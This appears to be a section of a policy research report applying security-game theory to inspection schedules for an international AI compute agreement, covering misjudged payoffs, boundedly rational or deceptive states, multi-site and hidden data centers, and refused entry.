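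The procedure cannot show that the odds were sensible, and it does not stop an inspectorate from dropping an unwelcome visit and blaming a cancelled flight. The inspectorate would have to publish every draw, including those that did not lead to a visit, so that other governments could see whether the cancellations favoured anyone.

Governments will also want inspectors to follow up on specific suspicions, which a pure lottery does not allow. The inspectorate could set aside a fixed share of visits for this and assign the rest by lottery. If it reserved a fifth of its visits in the five-site example, and those visits never caught anything, the state's best payoff would rise from 2.53 to 3.36. Good intelligence would offset some or all of that increase.

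## When the inspector misjudges what the state wants

The schedules described so far depend on estimates of what a violation at each site is worth to the state. An inspector can count chips and measure a power supply, but has to guess how much a government wants a secret training run and how much it fears discovery.

### What a wrong estimate costs

In the five-site example, the inspector believes an undetected violation at site 4 is worth 4 to the state. It visits that site with probability 10.5%, and the state's best payoff is 2.53. Suppose an undetected violation there is really worth 8, perhaps because the site's chips have faster connections than the inspector realized. Under the same schedule, the state expects 0.895 × 8 − 0.105 × 10 = 6.1 from a violation at site 4.

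Part of that rise would have happened anyway, since the state has a better site to exploit. An inspector who knew the true value would visit site 4 with probability 25.5% and hold the state's best payoff to 3.42. The error therefore accounts for about 2.7 of the rise.

Overestimating a site's value to the state does less harm than underestimating it. If the inspector believes site 4 is worth 8 when it is worth only 4, the state's best payoff is 3.42 instead of 2.53, an increase of about 0.9. Overestimating a site takes a few visits from each of the other sites, while underestimating it leaves that one site underinspected, and the state can target it directly.

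Errors that affect every site alike do little harm. If all five gains are 2 higher than the inspector thinks, its schedule leaves the state with a best payoff of 4.32, compared with 4.05 under the ideal schedule. If the inspector gets all the gains and penalties wrong by the same factor, the ideal schedule doesn't change. Whether or not the errors are the same at every site, if no estimated gain is off by more than 1 and the inspector has the penalties right, the state's best payoff is at most 2 above the lowest the inspector could have achieved.

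### Schedules for uncertain payoffs

An inspector who knows that it might be wrong about site 4 has several ways to plan for this.

A Bayesian schedule minimizes the probability-weighted average of the best payoff that each possible type of state can get. In this example, the inspector should schedule as if site 4 were worth 4 when the chance that it is worth 8 is below 25%, and as if it were certainly worth 8 when that chance is above 25%. The method guarantees the best average result if the types and probabilities are right, but the guarantee doesn't cover a type that the inspector left off the list.

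With payoff intervals, the inspector gives each of the state's gains a range, such as 4 to 8, without assigning probabilities, and looks for the schedule that minimizes the state's highest possible expected payoff. A higher gain can only raise the state's expected payoff, so the worst case is the top of every range, and the inspector can use the usual method with those values. The state's best payoff then cannot exceed the computed figure if the true gains lie within their ranges, though wide ranges make this guarantee weak.

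A third method minimizes regret, the gap between the inspector's result and what the inspector could have achieved with the right information. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) traces the use of intervals and regret in security games to papers from 2011 to 2014.

The inspector can ignore the state's wishes and consider only its own losses. A minimax schedule minimizes the inspector's largest expected loss at any site. If undetected violations at five sites would cause losses of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the inspector visits the first three with probabilities of 49%, 36% and 15%. Its expected loss is then at most 5.11, whatever the state wants.

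| Schedule | Visit probability at site 4 | State's best payoff if site 4 is worth 4 | State's best payoff if site 4 is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 4 | 10.5% | 2.53 | 6.11 |
| Assumes 8, the top of the interval | 25.5% | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Smallest possible regret | 21.8% | 3.20 | 4.08 |
| Minimax on the inspector's losses | 0% | 4.00 | 8.00 |

The minimax schedule does badly in this table, and is a poor choice for deterrence, because it protects the inspector from harm without regard to the state's temptation to cheat. The interval method seems the safest of the four for deterrence because it is designed for the more harmful kind of error.

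### Small errors near a tie

An inspector that wants to limit its own losses can, as shown earlier, steer the violation to site 4 by visiting that site slightly less often. This limits its expected loss to 3.60, but the state then prefers site 4 by only 0.1. If site 1 is worth 10.2 to the state instead of the 10 the inspector assumed, the state violates there, and the inspector's expected loss rises to 6.25.

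In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that this fragility is typical in a broad class of games. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader. When they fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which either involves no randomization or is unstable.

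The proof divides all possible commitments into regions according to the follower's best response. Within a region, the leader's payoff changes linearly with the probabilities, so the best point is at a corner. A corner that involves randomization lies where two regions meet, so the follower is indifferent between two responses there. The probability that the leader is also indifferent between them is zero.

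The theorem covers games in which every combination of choices has its own independent payoff. In a security game, many combinations share a payoff, so the proof does not carry over directly, although the five-site example behaves the same way. Bulinski and colleagues also note that the problem never arises in zero-sum games. An inspector who minimizes the state's best payoff therefore avoids the problem, because that payoff is the same however the state breaks a tie.

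Other inspectors can build in a margin of safety. Suppose the inspector requires that the state prefer site 4 by 1.0. It then visits site 4 with probability 5.5%, and its expected loss rises only from 3.60 to 3.78. Site 1 would now have to be worth more than 11.6 to the state before the state switched to it. However, the state's payoff also rises, from 2.60 to 3.23, so this remedy suits an inspector who has given up on deterrence and wants to limit the damage.

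A margin still assumes that the state wants as much as it can get, though some governments may want only enough to meet a particular goal. In a counterexample by Bulinski and colleagues, the follower chooses between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or nothing. A leader who prefers the gamble can set the odds so that a follower maximizing its average payoff is just willing to take it. A follower who needs only 1 takes the safe option instead, which leaves the leader worse off. Likewise, a government content with one modest secret cluster might ignore the site that the inspector meant to tempt it with.

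### Random payoffs make the problem look easier

Real payoffs are hard to obtain, and security agencies do not publish theirs, so researchers often test their methods on random payoffs. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) builds more realistic games from public data. Its game about protecting infrastructure in Manhattan's Chinatown values each of 23 places by its type and surrounding population. Its game about poaching uses the recorded movements of elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon.

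In the Chinatown game, with patrols that cover one place each, the defender's expected payoff was −0.43 with realistic values and −0.21 on average with random ones. The gap was wider when patrols could cover several places, with payoffs of −0.41 for realistic values and about −0.03 or better for random ones. Results from the elephant games were less consistent. With patrols that covered several places, the defender did worse in the realistic game than in one random version but better than in the other two.

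Randomly drawn payoffs usually help the defender because the attacker's gains then don't closely track the defender's losses. With many sites, at least one probably attracts the attacker but hardly matters to the defender, who can steer the attack there. Krever and colleagues proved that in one class of random games, a defender with a single patrol can keep its expected loss within a limit inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sites. With 10,000 sites instead of 100, that limit is ten times lower.

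AI inspection is unlikely to offer such convenient sites, because a large secret training run is valuable to the state for much the same reason it alarms everyone else. But the values in the realistic games come from formulas that the researchers chose, and nobody has checked those values against an attacker's preferences.

### Choosing better options more often, but not always

So far the state has always chosen the site with the highest expected payoff. People are less consistent. Quantal response is a model in which they choose better options more often than worse ones, but sometimes make mistakes. If u(i) is the expected payoff from option i, the probability of choosing it is

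e^(λ × u(i)) / (sum of e^(λ × u(j)) over all options j)

The parameter λ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches perfect rationality.

With λ at 0.5 and the usual five-site schedule, the state has a 21% chance of violating at each of sites 1 to 4 and a 16% chance of violating at site 5. The inspector loses 4.54 on average, because it can no longer rely on the state violating at site 4. Visiting sites 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 44%, 35% and 21% reduces this loss to 4.17. But if the state is perfectly rational, it violates at site 4 and the inspector loses 4.

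Experiments support making some allowance for attackers' mistakes. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) had online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and security intelligence experts play the attacker against different schedules. The experts made more rational choices, but a schedule based on a version of quantal response still did better against the experts than one that assumed perfect rationality. It also beat MATCH, a robust method that does not model how attackers decide, by a smaller margin. MATCH had outperformed an earlier quantal response method, so the advantage depends on the version of the model and on how much data there is to fit it.

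The Coast Guard's PROTECT system uses quantal response, and the PAWS system for rangers learns from poachers' past behavior. Other models describe more specific errors. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) compares quantal response with two of these models and notes that there is no consensus on which fits people best.

Anchoring is a bias in which people see probabilities as more equal than they are. If the state's estimate of each visit probability is halfway between the true value and 20%, it believes inspectors visit site 1 about 29% of the time instead of 37%. It then prefers site 1, where the inspector has the most to lose.

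Prospect theory assumes that people weigh losses more than gains of the same size, usually by an estimated factor of 2.25. At that ratio, a state that would gain 10 if undetected and lose 10 if caught is deterred by a 31% chance of detection, instead of the 50% needed if it weighed gains and losses equally. This assumes the state judges the odds correctly. Prospect theory also predicts how people distort probabilities, but the experiments in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* contradicted that prediction.

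### Do online workers and poachers resemble governments?

The experiments tested where people attack, but the main question under an agreement is whether a government violates at all. Quantal response predicts this poorly. Suppose compliance is worth 0 and a violation at any of the five sites is worth −0.1. A rational state would comply, but with λ at 0.5 the model predicts a violation 83% of the time, because five of the state's six options are violations. With 50 such sites the figure rises to 98%, although the state has no more reason to cheat than before.

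The fitted numbers do not transfer either, because the value of λ depends on the units of payoff. If one of two options is better by 1, a λ of 0.5 means people choose it 62% of the time. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten and λ stays the same, the figure becomes 99%. A value that fits online workers playing for small sums, or poachers setting snares, therefore has no clear meaning for a government weighing military advantage against sanctions.

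Getting enough data would also be difficult. Żychowski and Mańdziuk trained a neural network to predict a defender's results without knowing the attacker's payoffs or biases, using 5,000 past examples for each game. At one inspection a month, collecting that many would take more than 400 years. Their simulated attackers also followed the assumed biases exactly, so the results show that a program can learn a known bias, which is easier than learning how a government thinks.

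Governments have analysts and months to compare options, which should make them more rational than a person choosing a target in a laboratory. The results with experts support this. But a small group of leaders may make the final decision, and like anyone else, they can misjudge odds or refuse to accept a loss.

Kraus reports that programs following a game-theoretic equilibrium did poorly in most experiments in which software negotiated with people. In one simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, the program's refusal to compromise frustrated the human negotiators, and talks often ended without an agreement. Kraus suggests that equilibrium strategies work better in security games because the attacker makes only one choice. An inspected government makes many, including whether to grant visas and how to answer questions, so its dealings with inspectors may be more like those negotiations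 than like an attack on an airport.

The laboratory evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust a schedule that works only against a perfectly rational state, but it gives much weaker support for replacing the rational model with one fitted to the mistakes of laboratory subjects.

### States that dislike risk

A state can also be uncertain about its own payoffs. Suppose a government doesn't know whether future AI training will favor one huge cluster or many small ones. A violation at a large site is worth 12 in the first case and nothing in the second, and these values are reversed for a violation at small sites. If the cases are equally likely, either violation is worth 6 on average.

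Sinha models players who dislike such uncertainty, mainly with a formula called entropic utility:

Value = −(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(−θ × payoff))

A larger θ means a stronger dislike of bad outcomes. With θ at 0.2, either option above is worth 3.03 to the state. Splitting its effort evenly yields 6 in both cases, so the state values the split at 6 and strictly prefers it. The formula treats a coin toss between the two options the same as an even split. This assumption suits a state with many small violations better than one planning a single training run.

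In a game based on elephant poaching in Lobéké, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more of the ten targets. The best response was to concentrate patrols where elephants appeared most often. Planning for the attackers' attitude to risk helped most when each patrol covered a single target and made almost no difference when patrols could cover several. The attackers were simulated, so the results do not show how risk-averse real poachers are.

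Sinha also proved that, under certain conditions, a risk-averse follower has a single best response that shifts gradually as the schedule changes. A small error in the payoffs then no longer moves the whole violation from site 4 to site 1. However, finding even an approximately optimal schedule is NP-hard for these games.

### A state that pretends to want something else

A state that knows an inspector is correcting its estimates by watching what the state does can act as if it had different payoffs. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, call this imitative deception, and their simulations show that it can cause the defender large losses.

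In the five-site example, the state could pretend not to mind being caught. The inspector would conclude that the state wants whatever harms the inspector most, and would adopt the minimax schedule. The state could then violate at site 3, which is consistent with that pretense, and expect to gain 3.62 instead of 2.53. The inspector's expected loss would rise from 3.60 to 5.11.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) found in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that manipulation normally leads the defender to the minimax schedule, which it could have computed without learning anything about the attacker. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that in several learning scenarios the follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal false payoffs.

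A state can gain more if it feigns one set of preferences and then acts on its real ones. Suppose it convinces the inspector that site 4 is worth 10 to it and site 1 is worth 4. The inspector swaps the two sites' visit probabilities, and a surprise violation at site 1 then gives the state an expected payoff of 7.90.

At first, the state loses nothing by keeping up this pretence, because the original schedule makes sites 1 and 4 equally attractive. But once the inspector has moved its visits, the state loses an average of 1.23 on each further violation at site 4, when it could have gained 2.53 by following its real preferences from the start. Over two months of this, the state gives up more than it gains from the surprise. It also has to predict how the inspector will interpret its behavior, which is difficult if the inspectorate keeps its estimation methods secret.

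Under an AI agreement, the pretence could be much easier. Inspectors would see few violations, if any, so they would have to infer the state's interests from construction, chip purchases and complaints. A government could protest loudly whenever a team visited site 4, to draw more teams there. Inspectors should give such signals less weight than facts that are hard to fake, such as the number of chips at a site.

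The inspector can also decide in advance how it will respond to what it learns. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy that assigns a schedule to each set of payoffs it might infer. In their tests, this gave the defender significantly better results than ignoring the manipulation. Under a simple policy of this kind, the inspector would change its estimate for any site by at most 2 in response to the state's behavior. The state in the example could then lower the apparent value of site 1 only to 8 and raise that of site 4 only to 6, and its surprise violation would yield 4.12 instead of 7.90. The same limit would also make the inspector slower to correct a first estimate that really was wrong.

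Pooling evidence from many countries creates another opportunity for deception. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, 2020) studied a group of attackers in which only one is deceptive and controls a share of the attacks. That attacker still gained significantly, and the defender did worse. A single government could similarly distort an inspectorate's estimate of what all governments want.

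### One state, several agencies

The game gives the state one set of payoffs, but a government contains ministries, armed services and state-owned companies that may want different things. Suppose the armed forces value the five sites at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, while a ministry of industry values them at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each would lose 10 if inspectors detected a violation. Deterring either of them alone takes 1.77 visits per period, but deterring both depends on how the government makes decisions:

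| Who can start a violation | Visits per period for full deterrence |
|---|---|
| Either agency alone | 2.26 |
| Only both together | 1.28 |

If either agency can act alone, the inspector has to deter whichever one wants each site more, but if both must agree, it needs to deter only the more reluctant one. Finding out who has to approve a training run could therefore help the inspector more than refining its estimate of the run's value. If control passes from one agency to the other, the inspector can treat them as two types in a Bayesian game.

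Some governments may have no consistent payoffs to estimate. Suppose three agencies decide by majority vote, and they rank three sites, from most to least preferred, as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Majorities then prefer site 1 to site 2, site 2 to site 3, and site 3 to site 1. No set of payoffs can represent this cycle, and the government's choice depends on the order of the votes. An inspector can still compute a minimax schedule, which doesn't use the state's payoffs, or plan for the highest value that any agency places on each site.

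The agency that gains from a violation may also escape most of the punishment. If sanctions fall mainly on exporters, the armed forces might bear only a quarter of the loss. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 2.5, their deterrence threshold at site 1 is 80%, compared with 50% for a government that counts the whole loss. An inspectorate that based its schedule on the national interest would then make too few visits to deter the people who make the decision.

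## Violations at several sites, hidden sites and refused entry

In the basic game, the state can commit only one violation, at a site on the inspector's list, and the inspection team can get in. A real government could cheat at several sites, build a data center that it never declares, or delay the inspectors at the gate.

### Cheating at several sites at once

In the five-site example with one visit per period, the state expects to gain 2.53 from a violation at any one of the sites that inspectors visit. Suppose instead that it violates at the three smallest sites at once, and that finding one violation ends all three and leaves the state with a total payoff of −10. Inspectors visit site 3 with probability 21.7%, site 4 with probability 10.5% and site 5 never, so they find a violation 32.2% of the time. Otherwise the state gains 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. Its expected payoff is 0.678 × 12 − 0.322 ×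 10 = 4.91, which is nearly twice the payoff from a single violation and the highest for any combination of sites.

Combining violations is profitable because the gains add up while the penalty stays the same. If the penalty were 10 for each site involved, the state would lose 1.54 on average by combining the three violations. To apply that penalty, inspectors would have to find the other two violations after discovering the first, so an agreement should let them visit a state's other sites immediately after any detection.

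The inspector can also change the schedule:

| | Schedule for one violation | Schedule for any combination |
|---|---|---|
| Visit probability, site 1 | 37.4% | 33.3% |
| Visit probability, site 2 | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| Visit probability, site 3 | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Visit probability, site 4 | 10.5% | 13.3% |
| Visit probability, site 5 | 0% | 6.7% |
| State's best payoff from one violation | 2.53 | 3.33 |
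| State's best payoff from any combination | 4.91 | 3.33 |

The new schedule visits each site in proportion to the value of a violation there. No schedule with one visit per period can hold the state's expected gain below 3.33. Site 1 alone, sites 2 and 5 together, and sites 3 and 4 together are each worth 10 to the state, and the team can reach only one of these groups per period. At least one group therefore has a visit probability of a third or less, and the state can expect to gain at least 3.33 by violating there. Site 5 now gets occasional visits because, if inspectors never went there, the state could add a violation there to any other at no extra risk.

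The effect is similar in the 85-site example. With 30 visits per period, a violation at one medium data center gives the state 2.05 on average. If visits to different sites are independent, violations at four medium centers give it 4.27. Adding a fifth lowers the figure to 4.17, because the extra risk outweighs the extra gain.

An inspector with enough visits to deter each single violation may already deter combinations of them. In the five-site example, deterring each single violation takes 1.77 visits per period, including a 37.5% chance of a visit to site 3 and a 28.6% chance of a visit to site 4. If these visits are independent, the inspector visits at least one of the two sites 55% of the time. Violating at both is worth 10 to the state, which has a deterrence threshold of 50%, so the state complies. The same holds for any gains and any shared penalty L. At the threshold for a gain of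 G, the state escapes detection with probability L / (G + L). With two sites, it escapes at both with probability L² / ((G₁ + L)(G₂ + L)), which is always lower than L / (G₁ + G₂ + L), the chance of escape needed to make the combination worthwhile.

This protection can fail if one team covers neighboring sites on the same trip. If every trip to site 4 also includes site 3, the chance of visiting at least one of them is only 37.5%, and the state gains 2.5 on average by violating at both.

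### What theory predicts for several violations

Korzhyk and colleagues analysed a version in which the state commits a fixed number of violations, each at a different site. Payoffs simply add up, so a detection at one site doesn't stop the violations elsewhere. For a single violation, they had proved that the best announced schedule also works if the state cannot see the odds, as long as teams can visit sites individually. With two violations this is no longer true, as an example with three sites and one visit shows:

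| Site | Inspector's payoff with a visit | Inspector's payoff without | State's payoff with a visit | State's payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

A violation at site 1 does great harm, and a visit there hardly reduces it. If the state knows the odds of a visit to each site, the inspector should still visit site 1 two thirds of the time, because this makes sites 2 and 3 as attractive to the state as site 1. If the state breaks the tie in the inspector's favour, it violates at sites 2 and 3, and the inspector gets −5. If the state cannot see the odds, visits to site 1 can't discourage it. The inspector should then divide its visits between sites 2 and 3, where they reduce the harm more. The state violates at site 1 and at one of the others, and the inspector gets −12.5.

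An inspector may not know whether the state can see the inspection odds. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to this and solving the larger game that results. In the example, suppose a state that cannot see the odds always violates at site 1 and one other site. The schedule that favours site 1 then gives the inspector −5 if the state sees the odds and −12.83 if it does not, while the alternative gives −12.5 either way. The inspector should therefore favour site 1 if the chance that the state knows the odds is above about 4%, and an inspectorate that publishes its odds can be far more confident than that.

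Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten sites for each combination of settings to see how often the schedules differ. They counted the games in which the announced schedule failed against a state that couldn't see it. That number rose most sharply between one violation and two, and failures were common across a wide range of settings with two or three violations.

The best commitment is also harder to compute when there can be several violations. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even when the payoffs from different sites simply add together. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) describes this hardness as weak, so methods may still exist that are fast when the payoffs are modest whole numbers.

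If one detection ends everything, the payoff at each site depends on what happens at the others. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, argue that models with additive payoffs miss important dependencies of this kind. Finding an equilibrium without additive payoffs is NP-hard in general, according to *Additive Security Games* (2022). The problem may be easier for an inspectorate because many of its sites are alike. In the 85-site example, only the number of sites of each type matters, so the inspector compares fewer than 8,000 combinations instead of 2⁸⁵.

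The inspector also has to guess how many violations the state will attempt. De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, studied a single guard who responds to alarms while an attacker watches. The attacker can use one attack to draw the guard away from a more valuable target. They proved that misjudging the number of attacks by one, in either direction, can make the guard's result worse by an arbitrarily large factor. A ratio can exaggerate a small difference, since a loss of 1 is a hundred times a loss of 0.01, and De Nittis and Gatti consider the difference between the two results a better measure. That difference grows with the size of the error. An inspectorate that sent every team to investigate one suspicious power reading could be drawn away from other sites in the same way, so it should keep selecting sites by lottery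 during an investigation.

### Splitting one training run

A state might also divide a single violation among several sites. This is easy for some AI work. Copies of a finished model can answer questions at different sites without exchanging data, and researchers can run many small experiments separately. Training one large model is harder to divide because the chips must repeatedly combine their updates to it.

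Suppose a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers, each stored in two bytes. Two sites training it together must send 200 gigabytes for each full exchange of updates, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, training takes 17 times as long as at a single site. If they could exchange updates only once every 500 steps without harming the model, training would take about 3% longer. Whether splitting training across sites is practical therefore depends mainly on how rarely the sites can exchange updates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists training with little communication among the trends that will make limits on computing harder to enforce.

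Even if the technology works, splitting a run gives inspectors more places to find it. In the 85-site example with 30 visits, suppose a run is worth 10 to the state and fits in one large data center. Running it there yields 2.05 on average. Splitting it among three medium centers yields 2.75, because inspectors visit those less often. If the run needs four medium centers, splitting it yields only 0.98, so the state prefers the large one.

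Splitting a run also lowers the chance that any one visit detects it. In the earlier example, inspectors who checked 24 chips had a 60% chance of detecting a run that used 4,000 of a site's 100,000 chips. If the state divides that run among ten such sites, each visit has a 9% chance, but inspectors can now detect the run at any of the ten. If they visit each site with probability 50%, they detect the divided run 36% of the time and the concentrated run 30% of the time. A state therefore gains from splitting mainly when it can use sites that inspectors neglect.

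### Sites that are not on the list

A hidden site has a visit probability of zero. Suppose the state could build one that is worth 3 to it on average, after accounting for the cost of building and concealing it and the risk of discovery. In the five-site example, inspectors need 0.89 visits per period to hold the state's payoff at the declared sites to 3. They could use the remaining 0.11 of a visit to lower that payoff to 2.53, but the state would then use the hidden site and still expect 3.

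| Value of a hidden site to the state | Useful visits per period at declared sites |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.31 |

Beyond these limits, extra effort should go into searching for hidden sites, which makes them less valuable by raising the risk of discovery. In the 85-site example, if a hidden data center were worth 3, only 21.4 of the 30 visits would be useful at the declared sites.

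The inspector should divide staff time between visits and searching so that the state expects the same payoff from a hidden site as from a declared one. Suppose a hidden site is worth 4 to the state in the five-site example, and searching lowers that value at a rate of 10 per visit's worth of staff time. The inspector should then move 0.10 of a visit to searching, which reduces the state's best payoff from 4 to 2.96. If searching were only a tenth as effective, the inspector should move 0.28 of a visit, and the payoff would fall only to 3.72. A poor search method takes more staff time than a good one, which is a reason to invest in better methods before hiring more people to search.

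Inspectors still need to visit declared sites, since the state would cheat there if the visits stopped. These visits can also help the search by revealing that chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

The devices and chip features that monitor declared data centers are of no use at a site where nobody has installed or checked them. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could still help. Whistleblowers help more when more people know about the site. If each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, a site that 200 people know about has a 63% chance of exposure that year, compared with under 10% for a site that 20 people know about.

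### How large a hidden data center could be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how detection changes with the size of a data center, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power). If a state does not try to hide its data centers, they expect detection to work for most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents and to become much less reliable below that.

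| H100-equivalents | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Little that is distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-meter container |

The figure of 10,000 relies on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. With only four such sites in the sample, a program that could find half of them on average would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

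Power records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Many other businesses use as much power as the smallest of these. If one of 1,000 candidate sites is hiding forbidden work, an inspectorate that visits 120 random candidates a year has about a 12% chance of reaching it that year. With 20,000 candidates, the chance is 0.6%. Inspectors therefore need information that narrows the list before they visit.

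Chip sales set only a loose limit on what a state could hide. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million or so to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even a tenth of those would be enough for a very large data center. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's list of large data centers, which was not meant to be complete, covered only 15% of the world's chips.

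All of this becomes less reliable if a state tries to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not then rule out hidden data centers of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They do expect the larger size to be hard to conceal, and they describe the evidence on active concealment as thin.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a strict limit on training, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the efficiency assumed earlier for 16 H100s, reaching those limits would take:

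| Limit on training, in FLOP | With 1,000 H100s | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 12 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 4 months | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁶ | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

A hidden site too small for satellites to recognize would need years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, and the state would risk discovery the whole time. The same site would need less than two weeks to exceed a limit of 10²⁴. The strictest agreements are therefore the hardest to protect against hidden sites. More efficient training methods will make this worse, because the limit will have to fall to keep covering the same capabilities.

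### Data centers under the sea

One suggestion for hiding computing is to put it on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could carry out a training run there with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Existing projects are much smaller. Microsoft ran a sealed capsule with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates small commercial modules off Hainan. Highlander's newer, partly submerged data center near Shanghai was using 2.3 MW in May 2026, while a run of the size studied would need 150 to 200 MW.

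Teague and colleagues found that power and cooling would be manageable. Maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many repairs require a technician to reseat or clean a connection by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A rich state could install a large number of spare parts in advance, but that would be very expensive and time-consuming.

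Once such a site was running, inspectors would have trouble finding it. Its heat would usually disperse before it was noticeable at the surface. Underwater microphones might pick up the electrical hum from about 5 to 20 km away, so they would probably have to be inside the host's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also make similar sounds. Construction would be easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables needed. But a state that finished the work before the agreement began could avoid that scrutiny.

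Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings are more likely hiding places than underwater sites. Their underwater estimates are rough, and they did not analyse the alternatives on land in the same detail, so the comparison is a judgement, but a plausible one because repairs are much easier on land. An inspectorate with a limited search budget should probably monitor cable ships and shipyards, which is fairly cheap, and put most of its effort into searching on land.

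### When the host refuses entry

The game changes if the state can turn inspectors away, because they learn nothing directly from a visit that never happens. Suppose that in the five-site example a refusal reduces the state's payoff by 4 but lets it keep the gain from the violation. With one visit per period, the inspector cannot lower the state's best payoff below 7.00. Full deterrence is impossible, because a state that refuses every visit to site 1 still gains 6 there.

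| Cost to the state of refusing | State's best payoff with one visit per period | Visits per period for full deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.00 | Impossible |
| 10 | 4.67 | 3.00 |
| 20 or more | 2.53 | 1.77 |

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can deal with this by making refusal a violation in its own right, and that inspectors can presume an uncooperative state is hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The table shows that the usual penalty of 10 is not enough. A state whose violation is detected loses its gain and incurs the penalty, while a state that refuses entry may keep the gain. For refusal at site 1 to be as bad for the state as detection, the penalty must be 20, or it can stay at 10 if the site must also shut down until inspectors get in.

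Presuming guilt from a refusal is fair only if compliant states rarely refuse. Suppose 10% of visits are to sites with a violation, and the state always refuses those. If it also refuses 5% of visits to compliant sites, 69% of refusals conceal a violation. If it refuses 30% of visits to compliant sites, perhaps to protect military secrets, the share falls to 27%. An agreement can offer states another way to protect their secrets, such as sending sampled chips to a neutral site. Refusing both the visit and the alternative is then stronger evidence of a violation, because a compliant state has fewer reasons to refuse both.

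Many hosts would delay or restrict a visit instead of refusing it. If each week of delay halves the chance that evidence of a violation survives, a visit that would have had a 60% chance of detecting the violation has only a 30% chance after one week. A two-week delay could also let a 12-day training run finish. Restrictions can be worse, because a host that chooses which half of a data center's halls to open can keep the violation in the other half. Inspectors who choose half the halls at random after they arrive keep half their chance of finding it. An agreement should therefore set a deadline for entry, count any longer delay as a refusal, and let the inspectors choose what to see.

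Even one excused refusal helps a cheating state. In the five-site example, the average wait for a visit to site 1 is 2.7 periods. A state that can turn away one team without consequences can keep cheating there until the second visit, which comes after 5.4 periods on average.

A great power can expect more tolerance than that. If refusal carries a penalty of 10 but other governments impose it only 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 4, as in the top row of the table. The state can also claim a technical objection or a security concern, which gives reluctant governments a reason to wait. A refusal is easier to excuse than a discovered training run because there is no evidence of what happened inside the site.

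### The record of challenge inspections

Inspectors who suspect a hidden site need the right to visit places the state hasn't declared. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections for such cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has them. Any member can ask for an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse.

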